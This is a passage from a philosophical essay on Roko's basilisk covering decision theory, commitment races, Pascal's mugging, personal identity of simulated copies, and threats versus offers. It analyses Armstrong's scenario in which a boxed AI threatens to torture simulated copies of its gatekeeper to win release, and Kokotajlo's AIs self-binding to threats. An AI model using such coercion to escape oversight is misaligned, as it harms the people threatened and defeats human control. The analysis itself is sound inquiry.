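Neither defence proves that refusing is right once a real letter has come. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of functional decision theory might do better over a lifetime than selfish followers of CDT. MacAskill suggests judging people and their acts separately. He argues that it can be rational to become someone who refuses blackmail, even though a particular refusal may be irrational. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. No calculation can settle their disagreement about whether a good decision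 is the one with the best results from now on or the one that belongs to the best overall plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory wins in every "fair" problem they know of, where the outcome depends on what a person would do and not on which theory she follows, but they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz also offers a case in which the theory seems to leave people worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. He prefers a miserable life to none, so he has children, while a follower of causal decision theory in his position stays childless and is happier. One commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision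 Theory"* accepted that having the children was the winning choice.

Another objection is that it's unclear when a prediction depends on Fiona's decision. A blackmailer who knows only that people from her town usually pay isn't modeling her reasoning, so her refusal wouldn't change whom he threatens, and she would pay just as Carl does. MacAskill points out that predictions range smoothly from crude statistics like this to full simulations, yet somewhere in that range Fiona would suddenly switch from paying to refusing. To say where, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a general account of when one thing depends on the output of someone's reasoning, which they acknowledge they don't have. Schwarz adds that they ask Fiona to imagine a mathematical function giving an answer that it doesn't give, and nobody has a good theory of how to reason from a mathematical falsehood.

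These objections are serious, but they give Roko's reader little reason to obey. Schwarz's victim already has a letter and MacAskill's can already see a bomb, whereas the AI that might punish Roko's reader hasn't decided anything yet. Even Carl could sensibly refuse in her place, because he would be refusing before the AI decided and might influence its decision. Schwarz also describes a way to refuse without any new decision theory. Someone who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer gets what she wants by refusing, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

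### Threateners who ignore refusal

The case for refusal depends on the threatener caring whether threats work. If a blackmailer ran his program against everyone without predicting anything, Fiona would pay the $1,000, just as she would buy shutters to keep a storm from wrecking her house. In both cases, paying doesn't make the danger more likely to arise.

A clever blackmailer would therefore want to be like a storm, unable to take refusals into account. If he makes himself that way and Fiona learns of it before she has committed to anything, she seems to have to give in. She could adopt a policy of refusing people who made themselves stubborn for profit and giving in to people who would have been stubborn anyway, but blackmailers would then pretend to have been stubborn all along. Nobody has shown how she could reliably tell the difference.

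Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers what happens when both sides understand this. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to do it first, but if both do it at once, they crash.

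Kokotajlo fears that AIs could get into such races, since an AI might make a commitment unbreakable by changing its own code. People usually can't do this. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it.

In Kokotajlo's account, an agent falls behind in a commitment race by learning about another agent's commitments before making its own, because it then adapts to them. So a person alive today could in principle lose to an AI that doesn't exist yet, by working out what the AI would do and then obeying. Yudkowsky's order not to think in detail about blackmailing superintelligences makes sense as advice for this situation. Someone who resolves to ignore all such threats before studying any of them has already made her commitment.

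Committing early is risky because agents do it when they know very little. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely, but define bullying by different standards of fair division. Suppose they are dividing $10 and the second AI has no use for more than $5. The first standard, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $5. The other, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first AI gets $6.67 of a possible $10 and the second gets $3.33 of a possible $5. If the first AI demands $6.67 in good faith and the second was built to use the Nash standard, the second will take the first for a bully and attack.

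Kokotajlo called these claims "weakly held" and said he wasn't certain the problem was big. One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that concern for reputation holds people back, and that an AI might not expect to live among others powerful enough to exploit a reputation for weakness. In September 2020 he added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to think about.

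### Accepting an unfair offer five times out of six

Yudkowsky's answer to stubborn demands comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes a way to split $10. If the other accepts, they split it that way, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who accepts anything can expect to be offered $1. A responder who rejects anything below $5 can't be exploited like this, but both players get nothing whenever she and an honest proposer disagree slightly about what is fair. According to the wiki page *Ultimatum Game*, people in experiments almost always accept $5 and are more likely to reject lower offers.

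Yudkowsky proposed a more exact version of this behaviour in a work of fiction, where children divide 12 sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for $10. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so she would have done better to ask for her fair share. The same reasoning gives an answer to larger demands:

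| Proposer demands | Responder accepts slightly less than | Proposer expects slightly less than | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% of the time | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

With this rule, the two AIs that disagreed about fairness would usually avoid a war. The second would accept the demand for $6.67 just under 75% of the time, so the first would gain nothing on average from asking for more than $5.

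The rule doesn't work against a proposer who can't respond to it, such as a stone with "$9" painted on it. The responder gets an average of $0.56 from the stone if she accepts 55.6% of the time, but $1 if she always accepts. Following the rule may still be worthwhile if other proposers are watching. Suppose they would demand $9 from someone who always gives in and $5 from someone who follows the rule. The rule then earns her more unless at least 90% of the proposers she meets are stones. But proposers might make themselves as unresponsive as stones because they expect to meet people who give in, which starts the commitment race again.

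Yudkowsky's rule is about dividing something that neither player can get alone. Blackmail is different, since the victim would have been better off if the blackmailer had stayed away. His fair share of her money is presumably nothing, so by the same logic she should refuse often enough that blackmailing her loses money on average. In mechanical blackmail, refusing just over 0.1% of the time would be enough, because the blackmailer loses so much from each refusal.

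Roko's AI would be much harder to discourage. In the earlier example, the AI gained 100 from one person's help and lost 1 by punishing her. If nobody would have helped without the threat, people would have to refuse more than 99% of the time for the AI to lose more than it gained by making the threat. They probably would, judging by how few people have changed their lives because of the basilisk.

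### How much of this is proved?

Someone who lists the situations an agent might face and how likely each one is can calculate which policy has the best average result. Demski's defence of refusal relies on this, and he limits the claim to single-player problems. The calculation for the $6 demand is also sound, as long as the proposer wants money and can predict how often the responder will refuse.

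Much less can be concluded when two agents predict each other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs that can read each other's code. He proved that a wide range of outcomes can be stable, in the sense that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. These outcomes include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also very lopsided deals, so extortion is still possible when the programs can read each other's code. It remains a conjecture that sufficiently intelligent agents would all learn to refuse threats.

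People who work on the problem still disagree about how hard it is. A LessWrong post from April 2025 was titled "Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). A year later the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, an AI that protects people might be made to care as much about a worthless token as about people. A blackmailer could then threaten the token instead, and if the bargaining failed, nobody would get hurt. This would make threats less harmful, but the AI would still have to decide whether to give in.

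### Pascal's wager

The policy argument has a gap when applied to the popular basilisk. Fiona pays only if a letter arrives, but Roko's AI sends no letters, so anyone who decides to obey has to pay without knowing whether there is a threat. Suppose Fiona thinks the torment would be a billion times as bad as losing the money, and that paying would make her safe. Then she should refuse only if her chance of being tormented for refusing is below one in a billion. Threatening people who would refuse is usually pointless, which makes the chance small, but it's hard to be confident that it is that small.

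The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used the same kind of reasoning to argue for belief in God. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only some worldly pleasures if not, so any chance that God exists, however small, makes belief the better bet. The basilisk argument replaces the infinite reward with an enormous punishment.

The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. Pascal's argument works equally well for any god who rewards believers, including gods who condemn each other's followers. In the eighteenth century, the French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. The objection applies to the basilisk too, because nobody knows which superintelligence will exist or what it will want. By 2020, Roko thought the two arguments shared a flaw, and this may be it.

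The possibility of many gods doesn't by itself justify unbelief, though. If ten equally likely gods each punish everyone who doesn't worship them, a worshipper of one risks punishment from nine and an atheist from all ten, so picking a god at random is still slightly safer than picking none. Cancelling Pascal's argument also requires a chance of a god who punishes believers and spares sceptics. Likewise, a second AI that punishes people for not helping it gives nobody a reason to refuse both AIs, but one that punishes people for helping could.

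### Two rival AIs

Suppose there are two possible AIs. Red would torment people who did not help to create it, and Blue would torment people who did help to create Red. A woman can help Red by giving away $20,000, and she considers torment as bad as losing $10 billion. Let *r* be the chance that Red will exist and carry out its threat, and *b* the chance that Blue will. If she helps, she can expect to lose $20,000 + *b* × $10 billion. If she refuses, she can expect to lose *r* × $10 billion. Helping is therefore better only when

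*r* − *b* > $20,000 / $10 billion = 2 in a million.

| Chance of Red | Chance of Blue | Expected loss if she helps | Expected loss if she refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 0 | $20,000 | $100,000 | Help |
| 10 in a million | 5 in a million | $70,000 | $100,000 | Help |
| 10 in a million | 9 in a million | $110,000 | $100,000 | Refuse |
| 10 in a million | 10 in a million | $120,000 | $100,000 | Refuse |
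| 1,000 in a million | 999 in a million | $10,010,000 | $10,000,000 | Refuse |

Red is 100 times as likely in the last row as in the others, but she should still refuse, because only the difference between the two chances matters. Someone worried about how likely the basilisk is should therefore also ask how likely its opposite is.

Refusal can be right even if the two chances differ, but the worse the punishment, the closer they have to be. If torment were as bad as losing $10 trillion, a difference of more than 2 in a billion would be enough to make her help, and the third row would change from "Refuse" to "Help". If the torment were infinite, any chance of Blue would make both of her expected losses infinite, and she couldn't compare them. The eternal torment in some popular versions therefore weakens the argument.

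### Are the rivals equally likely?

There are some reasons to think that the basilisk and its opposite are not equally likely. People who dismiss the basilisk by imagining its opposite often assume that they are, which is a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing about either.

Red has a clearer motive, since its threat might help bring it into existence. It is also famous, and somebody might build it, seriously or as a joke. But an AI with different goals might punish people who had funded its competitor, either out of a grudge or to deter such funding in future. People horrified by Red might design an AI to punish anyone who had helped Red. The AIs that Ziz LaSota feared would have punished people for trying to protect humanity, which is what Roko's donors were doing. Like Red, these rivals would gain nothing by punishing people who couldn't foresee the punishment.

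We have no reason to think these considerations balance exactly, so perfect symmetry is only an assumption. But nobody can say with any confidence which side is stronger. A woman who gives away $20,000 out of fear of Red is relying on a guess about a difference of a few parts in a million between two AIs that nobody has designed.

Someone committed to maximizing expected value could reply that she has to act on her best guess anyway, and that with high enough stakes even a tiny lean towards Red would justify obeying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with this reasoning in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous magical reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh his doubts, so anyone who reasons like Pascal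 can be robbed in the same way.

One way to avoid this is to limit how much any outcome can count. If no punishment can count as more than a million times as bad as losing the money, she can ignore threats with less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming true. But suffering beyond the limit then makes no difference to her decision, which is hard to accept when the suffering is somebody else's. Still, this seems less bad than giving money to everyone with a sufficiently frightening story.

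Red needs helpers, so by obeying it to protect herself, she makes it slightly more dangerous for everyone who can't or won't help it.

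## Does a threat against a simulated copy threaten you?

In the popular version of the basilisk, the victim may die long before the AI exists. Suppose a woman keeps her $20,000 in 2026 and dies in 2070. The AI arrives in 2100 and torments a simulated copy of her. In 2026, she might have reason to worry about this because she believes the copy will be her. She might also suspect that she is already the copy, living in a simulated 2026. Or she might care about the copy as she would about anyone facing torture.

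RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* argues that a threat against a simulated copy is meaningless to anyone who doesn't believe the copy will be her, because she won't feel its pain. The article doesn't consider other reasons the threat might matter to her. A person can pity a copy, or fear that she is one, without accepting any particular theory of what makes her the same person over time.

In each case the copy has to be able to suffer. The popular version of the basilisk relies on the pattern view of minds, a form of functionalism, which implies that a faithful emulation could suffer. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle reply that a simulated brain feels no more pain than a simulated storm makes anything wet. If they are right, punishing the copy would hurt no one, and the threat fails regardless of the rest of the argument.

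### Will the copy be you?

In the seventeenth century, John Locke tied a person's survival to memory. Modern psychological views add beliefs, intentions and character. On these views, a future person is you if an unbroken chain of these psychological links connects you to them. An emulation made from a complete scan of the woman's brain would remember her childhood and worry about whatever she had left unfinished, so many defenders of psychological views would say that the emulation is her. Others require the chain to have its normal cause, the continued working of the same brain, so they would say that the copy only resembles her.

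On bodily views, such as the one Eric Olson defended in *The Human Animal* (1997), she is a living human animal and ends when that animal dies. The emulation is a new person with false memories of being her. Bernard Williams gave a well-known argument in support of such views in 1970. In his example, you are told that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that a surgeon will first replace all your memories with another person's. Most people would still be afraid. If that fear is reasonable, it is fear for the body, and in the basilisk scenario the body died long before the punishment.

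Psychological views also have a problem when there is more than one copy. If the AI makes two, they are different people, so they can't both be her, and there is no reason to think that one is her rather than the other. Some philosophers therefore say that a copy is her only if it has no rival. But then if the AI doubled the torment by making a second copy, neither copy would be her, and she would not be tormented at all.

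Derek Parfit drew a different conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys his body and builds a replica on Mars out of new matter. Once we know that the body is gone and the memories continue, Parfit thought, there is no further fact about whether the traveller survived. He argued that what matters is psychological connection, whatever causes it, and that several replicas can each have it. On this view, leaving a replica behind is about as good as surviving in the ordinary way, and if that replica is tormented, it is about as bad for you as being tormented yourself.

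Parfit's connections come in degrees, though. A copy with a tenth of the woman's memories would give her less reason for fear than a full emulation. The billions of years of torment in some retellings also add less reason for fear than they seem to. After the first few thousand years, the victim might remember nothing of 2026, so the later suffering would be less and less hers, although it would be just as bad for whoever felt it.

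Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 54% leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill her, and about 27% thought she would survive.

Anyone who hopes to live on as an upload has to treat the threat as one against themselves. Suppose the woman pays a company to preserve her brain so that a future AI can emulate it. She expects to wake up because the emulation will have her memories and character. But an AI could run the same emulation in a torture chamber, where it would have the same memories and character, so by her own reasoning she would wake up there too. She could consistently say that a scan preserves her while a reconstruction from old emails does not, but this should reassure her little, because she is paying to make her brain available for scanning.

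RationalWiki's editors suggest treating identification with copies as an arbitrary choice that gives considerable power to anyone who can make copies. They are right about the power, but someone who thinks the copy will be her can't drop that belief just because she would be safer without it, since her safety has no bearing on whether it is true. Their suggestion makes more sense on Parfit's view, where the facts about bodies and memories may leave open how much to care about a copy.

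### Might you already be the copy?

Stuart Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you", from February 2010, describes an immediate threat. Dave is at a text terminal, talking to an AI that he refuses to release. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will start all the copies in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, give them exactly his experiences since then, and torture only those who refuse to release it. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

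The threat can worry Dave even if he doesn't think any copy will be him, because he may wonder which of these people he is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. If there are *N* copies and one original, and he has no reason to favour any of them, he should give each a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). His probability of being a copy is then *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 50% with one copy and about 99.99997% with three million. VICE's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* retells the puzzle with a trillion copies.

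The philosopher Adam Elga defended this kind of reasoning in 2004 in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. His Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force has built a duplicate of him, who is having the same experiences in a replica of his battlestation, and it will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. The duplicate also remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, so Dr. Evil can't use his memories to work out which of the two he is. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original, and that he should surrender.

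Elga argues for the equal odds with a story about a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes should still give heads a probability of 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.

Let *a* be the probability Al would give to being Al if both of them woke up. When only one of them wakes, either the coin landed heads and he is Al (weight 0.1 × *a*), or it landed tails and he is the duplicate (weight 0.9 × (1 − *a*)). The probability of heads stays at 10% only if *a* is one half.

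Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. If Al begins 90% sure that he is Al, both weights come to 0.09 and his probability for heads rises to 50%. Waking up then gives him evidence about the coin, because how it landed now depends on who he is. The 10% figure is right only if he already accepts equal odds. Elga replied by email that his claim about the coin could be assumed without a defence. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo don't find the claim convincing on its own, but they still consider equal odds a reasonable default, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

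Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects even the default. He distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign exact odds, from uncertainty, where we don't. In one example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, can say there is a one-in-six chance that he rolled a two, until she hears him celebrating a win. Now he rolled a two only if the second horse won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Weatherson thinks that people who don't know who they are should likewise have a range of probabilities, perhaps from 20% to 80%, rather than an exact figure.

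A range like that prevents the AI from making Dave almost certain that he is a copy just by creating millions of them, though it doesn't make him safe. Weatherson also shows that equal odds fail if there are infinitely many duplicates, since each would get a probability of zero even though Dave must be one of them. This matters less here, because an AI in a box has a finite computer.

### Do the copies exist, and do they share your evidence?

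Dr. Evil knows that the Philosophy Defense Force never lies, but Dave has only the word of an AI that is trying to get out. Suppose he gives a 1% chance to its having made the copies. Elga's principle covers only people in the same possible world, so Dave can use it to divide that 1% equally among the original and the copies, but not to decide how large it should be. He should then put his chance of being a copy at 0.01 × *N*/(*N* + 1), which stays below 1% however many copies the AI claims to have made.

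Some philosophers prefer the self-indication assumption, which gives a possibility more weight the more people it contains who might be you. Dave's chance of being a copy is then 0.01 × *N*/(1 + 0.01 × *N*), which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

| Copies the AI claims to have made | Chance of being a copy if the 1% stays fixed | Chance under the self-indication assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
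| 100 | 0.99% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | just under 1% | 99.99% |

Nick Bostrom objected that someone who followed this rule could be nearly sure of a cosmological theory without looking through a telescope, because it predicts a trillion times as many people as its rival. The rule also lets the AI make Dave more afraid just by naming a larger number, unless he trusts bigger claims proportionally less. Keeping the 1% fixed seems better, and it makes the AI's honesty matter far more than the size of its threat.

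The copies also have to belong to the group of people Dave might be. In *Does it come with a 14-Gyr warranty?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed a similar argument, that our whole universe is probably a simulation. He granted that the argument assumes simulated beings are conscious, but said it also assumes they belong to the same "reference class" as people outside the simulation, so that you should equally well imagine yourself being any of them.

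An AI at a text terminal probably couldn't make copies that qualify under Elga's principle. If it has only exchanged messages with Dave, it can't know what his kitchen looks like or what his grandmother used to sing. If he is the real Dave and remembers those things, the AI's copies don't share his experiences. The AI could have invented a man with memories of a kitchen and a grandmother, and Dave might be that man. But then no real person outside has the same memories, so the principle doesn't apply. The remaining worry is the ordinary one that Dave's whole life is an illusion, and Elga thinks it reasonable to give such worries very little credence.

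Weatherson points out that some philosophers would deny that even a perfect copy shares Dave's evidence. On Timothy Williamson's view, your evidence is what you know. A man who can see his hands knows that he has them, while a copy with no hands only seems to know it. Elga has to reject this view, but it offers Dave little practical help anyway, because the copy would feel just as sure that it had hands.

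Even if Dave were nearly certain that he was a copy, he shouldn't necessarily release the AI. Suppose it has made three million copies of him and would kill all eight billion people on Earth if it got out. A copy's button doesn't release the AI, so a copy who presses it only saves himself. But the copies reason exactly as the real Dave does, so if they press the button, he does too, and eight billion people die to prevent three billion years of torture. He has to weigh the deaths against the torture, and also consider the chance that the AI would never have made the copies if it had expected him to refuse.

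Elga was uneasy that, on his argument, the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in his battlestation, each in the same mental state as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains that faced torture for not surrendering, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions.

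Auerbach's Slate article brought this kind of doubt into the basilisk, where it fits badly. A copy that wakes up in a torture chamber in 2100 does not have the experiences of a woman reading in her kitchen in 2026. She would have reason to wonder whether she is in a simulation only if the AI also simulated her 2026, with copies who read about the basilisk and decide whether to pay. The AI could look up what she decided without running those copies, and a simulated $20,000 couldn't help anybody build the AI. The simulation's only use would be to worry the original woman, and that works only if she can tell decades earlier that the AI will really run it.

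### A simulated player of Newcomb's problem

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses the same uncertainty to give a new answer to Newcomb's problem. He argues that the Predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail to be almost perfectly accurate. If functionalism is true, the simulation is conscious. The player therefore can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one, and Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half.

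If she is the real player, leaving the open box behind costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in it for the real player. If both possibilities are equally likely, the average benefit of taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. So even a follower of CDT should take one box, without relying on logical decision theory. Neal still recommends taking both boxes when the Predictor relies on statistics about similar people, because then nobody is simulating her.

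Neal's conclusion depends on the simulated player caring about the real one, since the Predictor will presumably shut the simulation down soon after the simulated player chooses. He thinks it would be bizarre not to care. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in the narrowest sense would have no reason to care about her own future either. If the player cared only about herself, she would choose as though she were the real player, and CDT would tell her to take both boxes. Neal accepts that if the simulation were a "zombie", with no experiences, she could be sure that she was not it.

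A basilisk cannot work the same way because its simulation would come too late. The simulated player can make the real one richer because the Predictor runs the simulation before it fills the box. Roko's AI could run its simulation only decades after the real donor had decided, so a simulated donor's generosity would not affect the real one.

### Copies as hostages

If a simulated player can care about the original, the original can also care about the copy. A threat to torture the copy is then ordinary hostage-taking, and it doesn't depend on a theory of identity any more than a kidnapper's threat to a parent does. The woman in 2026 can be certain that she is the original and will be dead by 2100, and still be horrified that someone will suffer because she kept her money.

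In Robin Sloan's story *Dead man's switch*, a young man takes AI models hostage that aren't copies of anyone in particular. He walks into an embassy armed only with a computer full of these models, which someone designed to experience as much as possible and reason as little as possible. The narrator calls them a "hyperhostage". The security people argue about whether the computer can run a trillion of them or only a hundred billion. There is no agreement that the models are conscious, but enough people worry that they might be for the plan to work.

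A hostage doesn't have to resemble the person being threatened. A copy of the woman would suffer no more than a copy of a stranger, though she might care more about someone who shared her memories, and more still about a copy of her child. Unlike a kidnapper, who has to find victims, an AI could create as many as its computers could run. Someone who adds up suffering would feel a billion times as much pressure from a billion copies as from one, so a benevolent person is easier to threaten this way than a callous one.

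Paying would still be odd, even apart from the risk that her money would help to build the AI. Many people are suffering now whom she could certainly help. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that the best ones can save a life for several thousand dollars. With $20,000 she could probably save a few real people, which is a better use of the money than trying to appease an AI that may never exist. Hostages are much harder to dismiss when somebody already holds them, as in Sloan's embassy.

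### How good a copy could anyone make?

To make a copy that might be her on a psychological view, an AI would have to reproduce the memories and character stored in her brain. The most direct way would be to map her brain and simulate it. Neuroscientists had done only small parts of this by 2026.

| Nervous system | Size | What researchers had done |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 neurons | Mapped the whole nervous system by 1986 |
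| Male fruit fly | About 166,000 neurons | Mapped the brain and nerve cord in 2025 |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | More than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses | Mapped it and recorded activity in many of its neurons, published in 2025 |
| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer | Nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses | Simulated it in 2025 |
| Human brain | About 86 billion neurons | Mapped only small pieces |

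The human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and roughly a million times the volume of the mapped piece of mouse cortex. The large simulation modeled a typical cortex, which its builders generated by combining data from many animals, so it did not copy any individual mouse or contain any animal's memories.

A map of a brain isn't yet enough to reproduce a mind, either. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for about forty years and still can't simulate everything a worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it. Simulations of the fly have gone better. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 of its neurons with a very simple model and correctly predicted several responses to taste and touch. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a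 simulated fly body, though separate software handled the details of its leg movements. Neither simulation has been shown to reproduce what a particular fly had learned.

Neal calls current technology "very, very far" from what his simulated player would need. He also doubts that even an excellent simulation would always make the same choices as the original, since a decision can depend on whether a memory happens to come to mind or a pencil breaks. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of every particle, although the brain may not depend on such fine detail. But once a person was running on a digital computer, making a million more copies would take little besides computing power.

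If someone died in 2070 without preserving her brain, there would be nothing to scan. RationalWiki's editors object that the information needed to rebuild her would no longer exist. A rough calculation supports them. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so storing one bit about each would take 10^14 bits. If she wrote a million words in her life, she would leave about 5 × 10^7 bits of text, two million times less. Many of the brain's details surely don't matter, and photographs, DNA and other people's memories would help. But a superintelligence can't recover a private thought if all the records of her life fit a different thought equally well.

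It could instead make a separate copy for every possible combination of the facts it doesn't know about her, but just 100 unknown yes-or-no facts would require about 10^30 copies. Even on Parfit's generous view, the one that matched her probably wouldn't be her, because nothing in her life would have caused the match. The rest would be other people who resembled her, and they would suffer just as much.

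A copy that could leave her unsure which one she is needs a different kind of accuracy. The copy and the simulated room around it must match everything she can notice or remember while she is making her choice. The copy needn't match parts of her brain that don't affect her experience, and it may have to last only a few minutes. A reconstruction that got her grandmother's song wrong could still be a person in pain, but it wouldn't be having her experiences.

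Language models already imitate individuals from much less information. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a model and asked it to answer a long social survey as each person would. It matched about 69% of their answers. The people themselves repeated only 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. However, in a 2025 Columbia University study covering 19 experiments, the correlation between people's answers and those of their "digital twins" averaged only about 0.2.

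These replicas reproduce some of a person's opinions and habits of speech. They lack the memories she never mentioned, and nobody has shown that they feel anything. There is therefore little reason to think a replica is her, and she could hardly mistake its situation for her own. It would be a real hostage only if it could suffer, which depends on the model and not on how well it imitates her. A convincing imitation could still make her family fear that it was suffering.

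## How do threats of simulated torment and offers of uploading compare and combine?

An AI that could run a person's mind on a computer could reward her as well as torment her. Suppose a woman with $20,000 expects to die in 2070, and a future AI would give her a long and happy life as an upload if she donated the money. This plan looks like an offer, and a plan to torment her for keeping the money looks like a threat, but "help me or I will not upload you" has the same form as "help me or I will torment you". To tell an offer from a threat, we need to know what would have happened to her otherwise.

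### What makes something a threat?

Philosophers call this point of comparison the baseline, and most recent work on it goes back to Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick thought that a man coerces a woman out of doing something if he tells her he will make her worse off for doing it, she believes him, and she holds back partly for that reason. The basilisk fits this account badly. Roko's AI doesn't tell people what it would do, so they have to work it out for themselves. Nozick also required the victim to give in, so an AI whose threats everyone ignored would have coerced nobody.

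His way of telling threats from offers is more useful here. It compares the outcome the person would like less with the normal course of events. A robber and a drug company could both say "Your money or your life". Someone who keeps her money normally keeps her life too, so the robber is threatening her. A patient who doesn't buy the drug normally dies of her disease, so the company is making her an offer.

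By this test, "help me or I will not upload you" is an offer to the woman with $20,000. If she refuses, she dies in 2070, as she expected to anyway. If the AI uploaded everyone else when they died, the same words would be a threat, because refusing would deprive her of something that everyone around her gets.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the one the recipient prefers should count, which makes this proposal a threat because the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all.

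An AI that could upload everyone at almost no cost might resemble the slave owner. If it owed people an upload, proposing to withhold one would be a threat even if it had never uploaded anybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test is whether the proposer would leave someone worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. A right to an upload is much less obvious than a right not to be beaten, though it would seem stronger if uploading became a routine medical treatment.

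Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, tried to explain coercion without settling who has a right to what. In one example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons him on an island and then offers him a terrible job there. The owner of the island's only other factory makes the same offer. Either job is better than starving on the beach, but Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces the worker, because only the kidnapper is keeping the worker from better jobs on the mainland. The other owner merely exploits him. Similarly, an AI that happened to be the only one able to upload people might exploit the woman by charging her $20,000. If it had shut down every rival first, it would be coercing her.

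Others think the cause of a person's predicament matters less. Kiener's *Coercion* describes Joel Feinberg's view that an offer coerces when the only alternative to accepting it is unacceptable, as when a millionaire will pay for treatment to save a poor woman's child only if she sleeps with him. By that standard, an AI that offers to upload a dying person might coerce her even if it had nothing to do with her illness.

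An AI that would upload its helpers and kill everyone else is harder to classify as a threat or an offer. Someone who assumes the AI will be built could see being uploaded as a benefit. Compared with a world in which nobody builds the AI, though, it is threatening her with death. The second comparison seems right, at least if the AI needs help like hers to exist, because by helping she would help create the danger she wants to escape.

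### Which would cost the AI less?

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people have to carry out a promise when it succeeds and a threat when it fails. An employer has to pay workers who turn up, but a robber doesn't have to shoot a victim who hands over her money.

The earlier example of 1,000 people shows how much this matters. Each person's help is worth 100 to the AI, and 10% of people would help without any inducement. Suppose people can tell perfectly what the AI will do, and that a threat or an offer raises the chance that each person helps to *p*. Either one then brings in extra help worth 100 × (*p* − 0.1) per person. With a threat, the AI has to punish the share of people who refuse, which is 1 − *p*. With an offer, it has to reward the share who help, which is *p*, including those who would have helped anyway. The most it can spend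 without losing overall is therefore:

- 100 × (*p* − 0.1) / (1 − *p*) on each punishment
- 100 × (*p* − 0.1) / *p* on each reward

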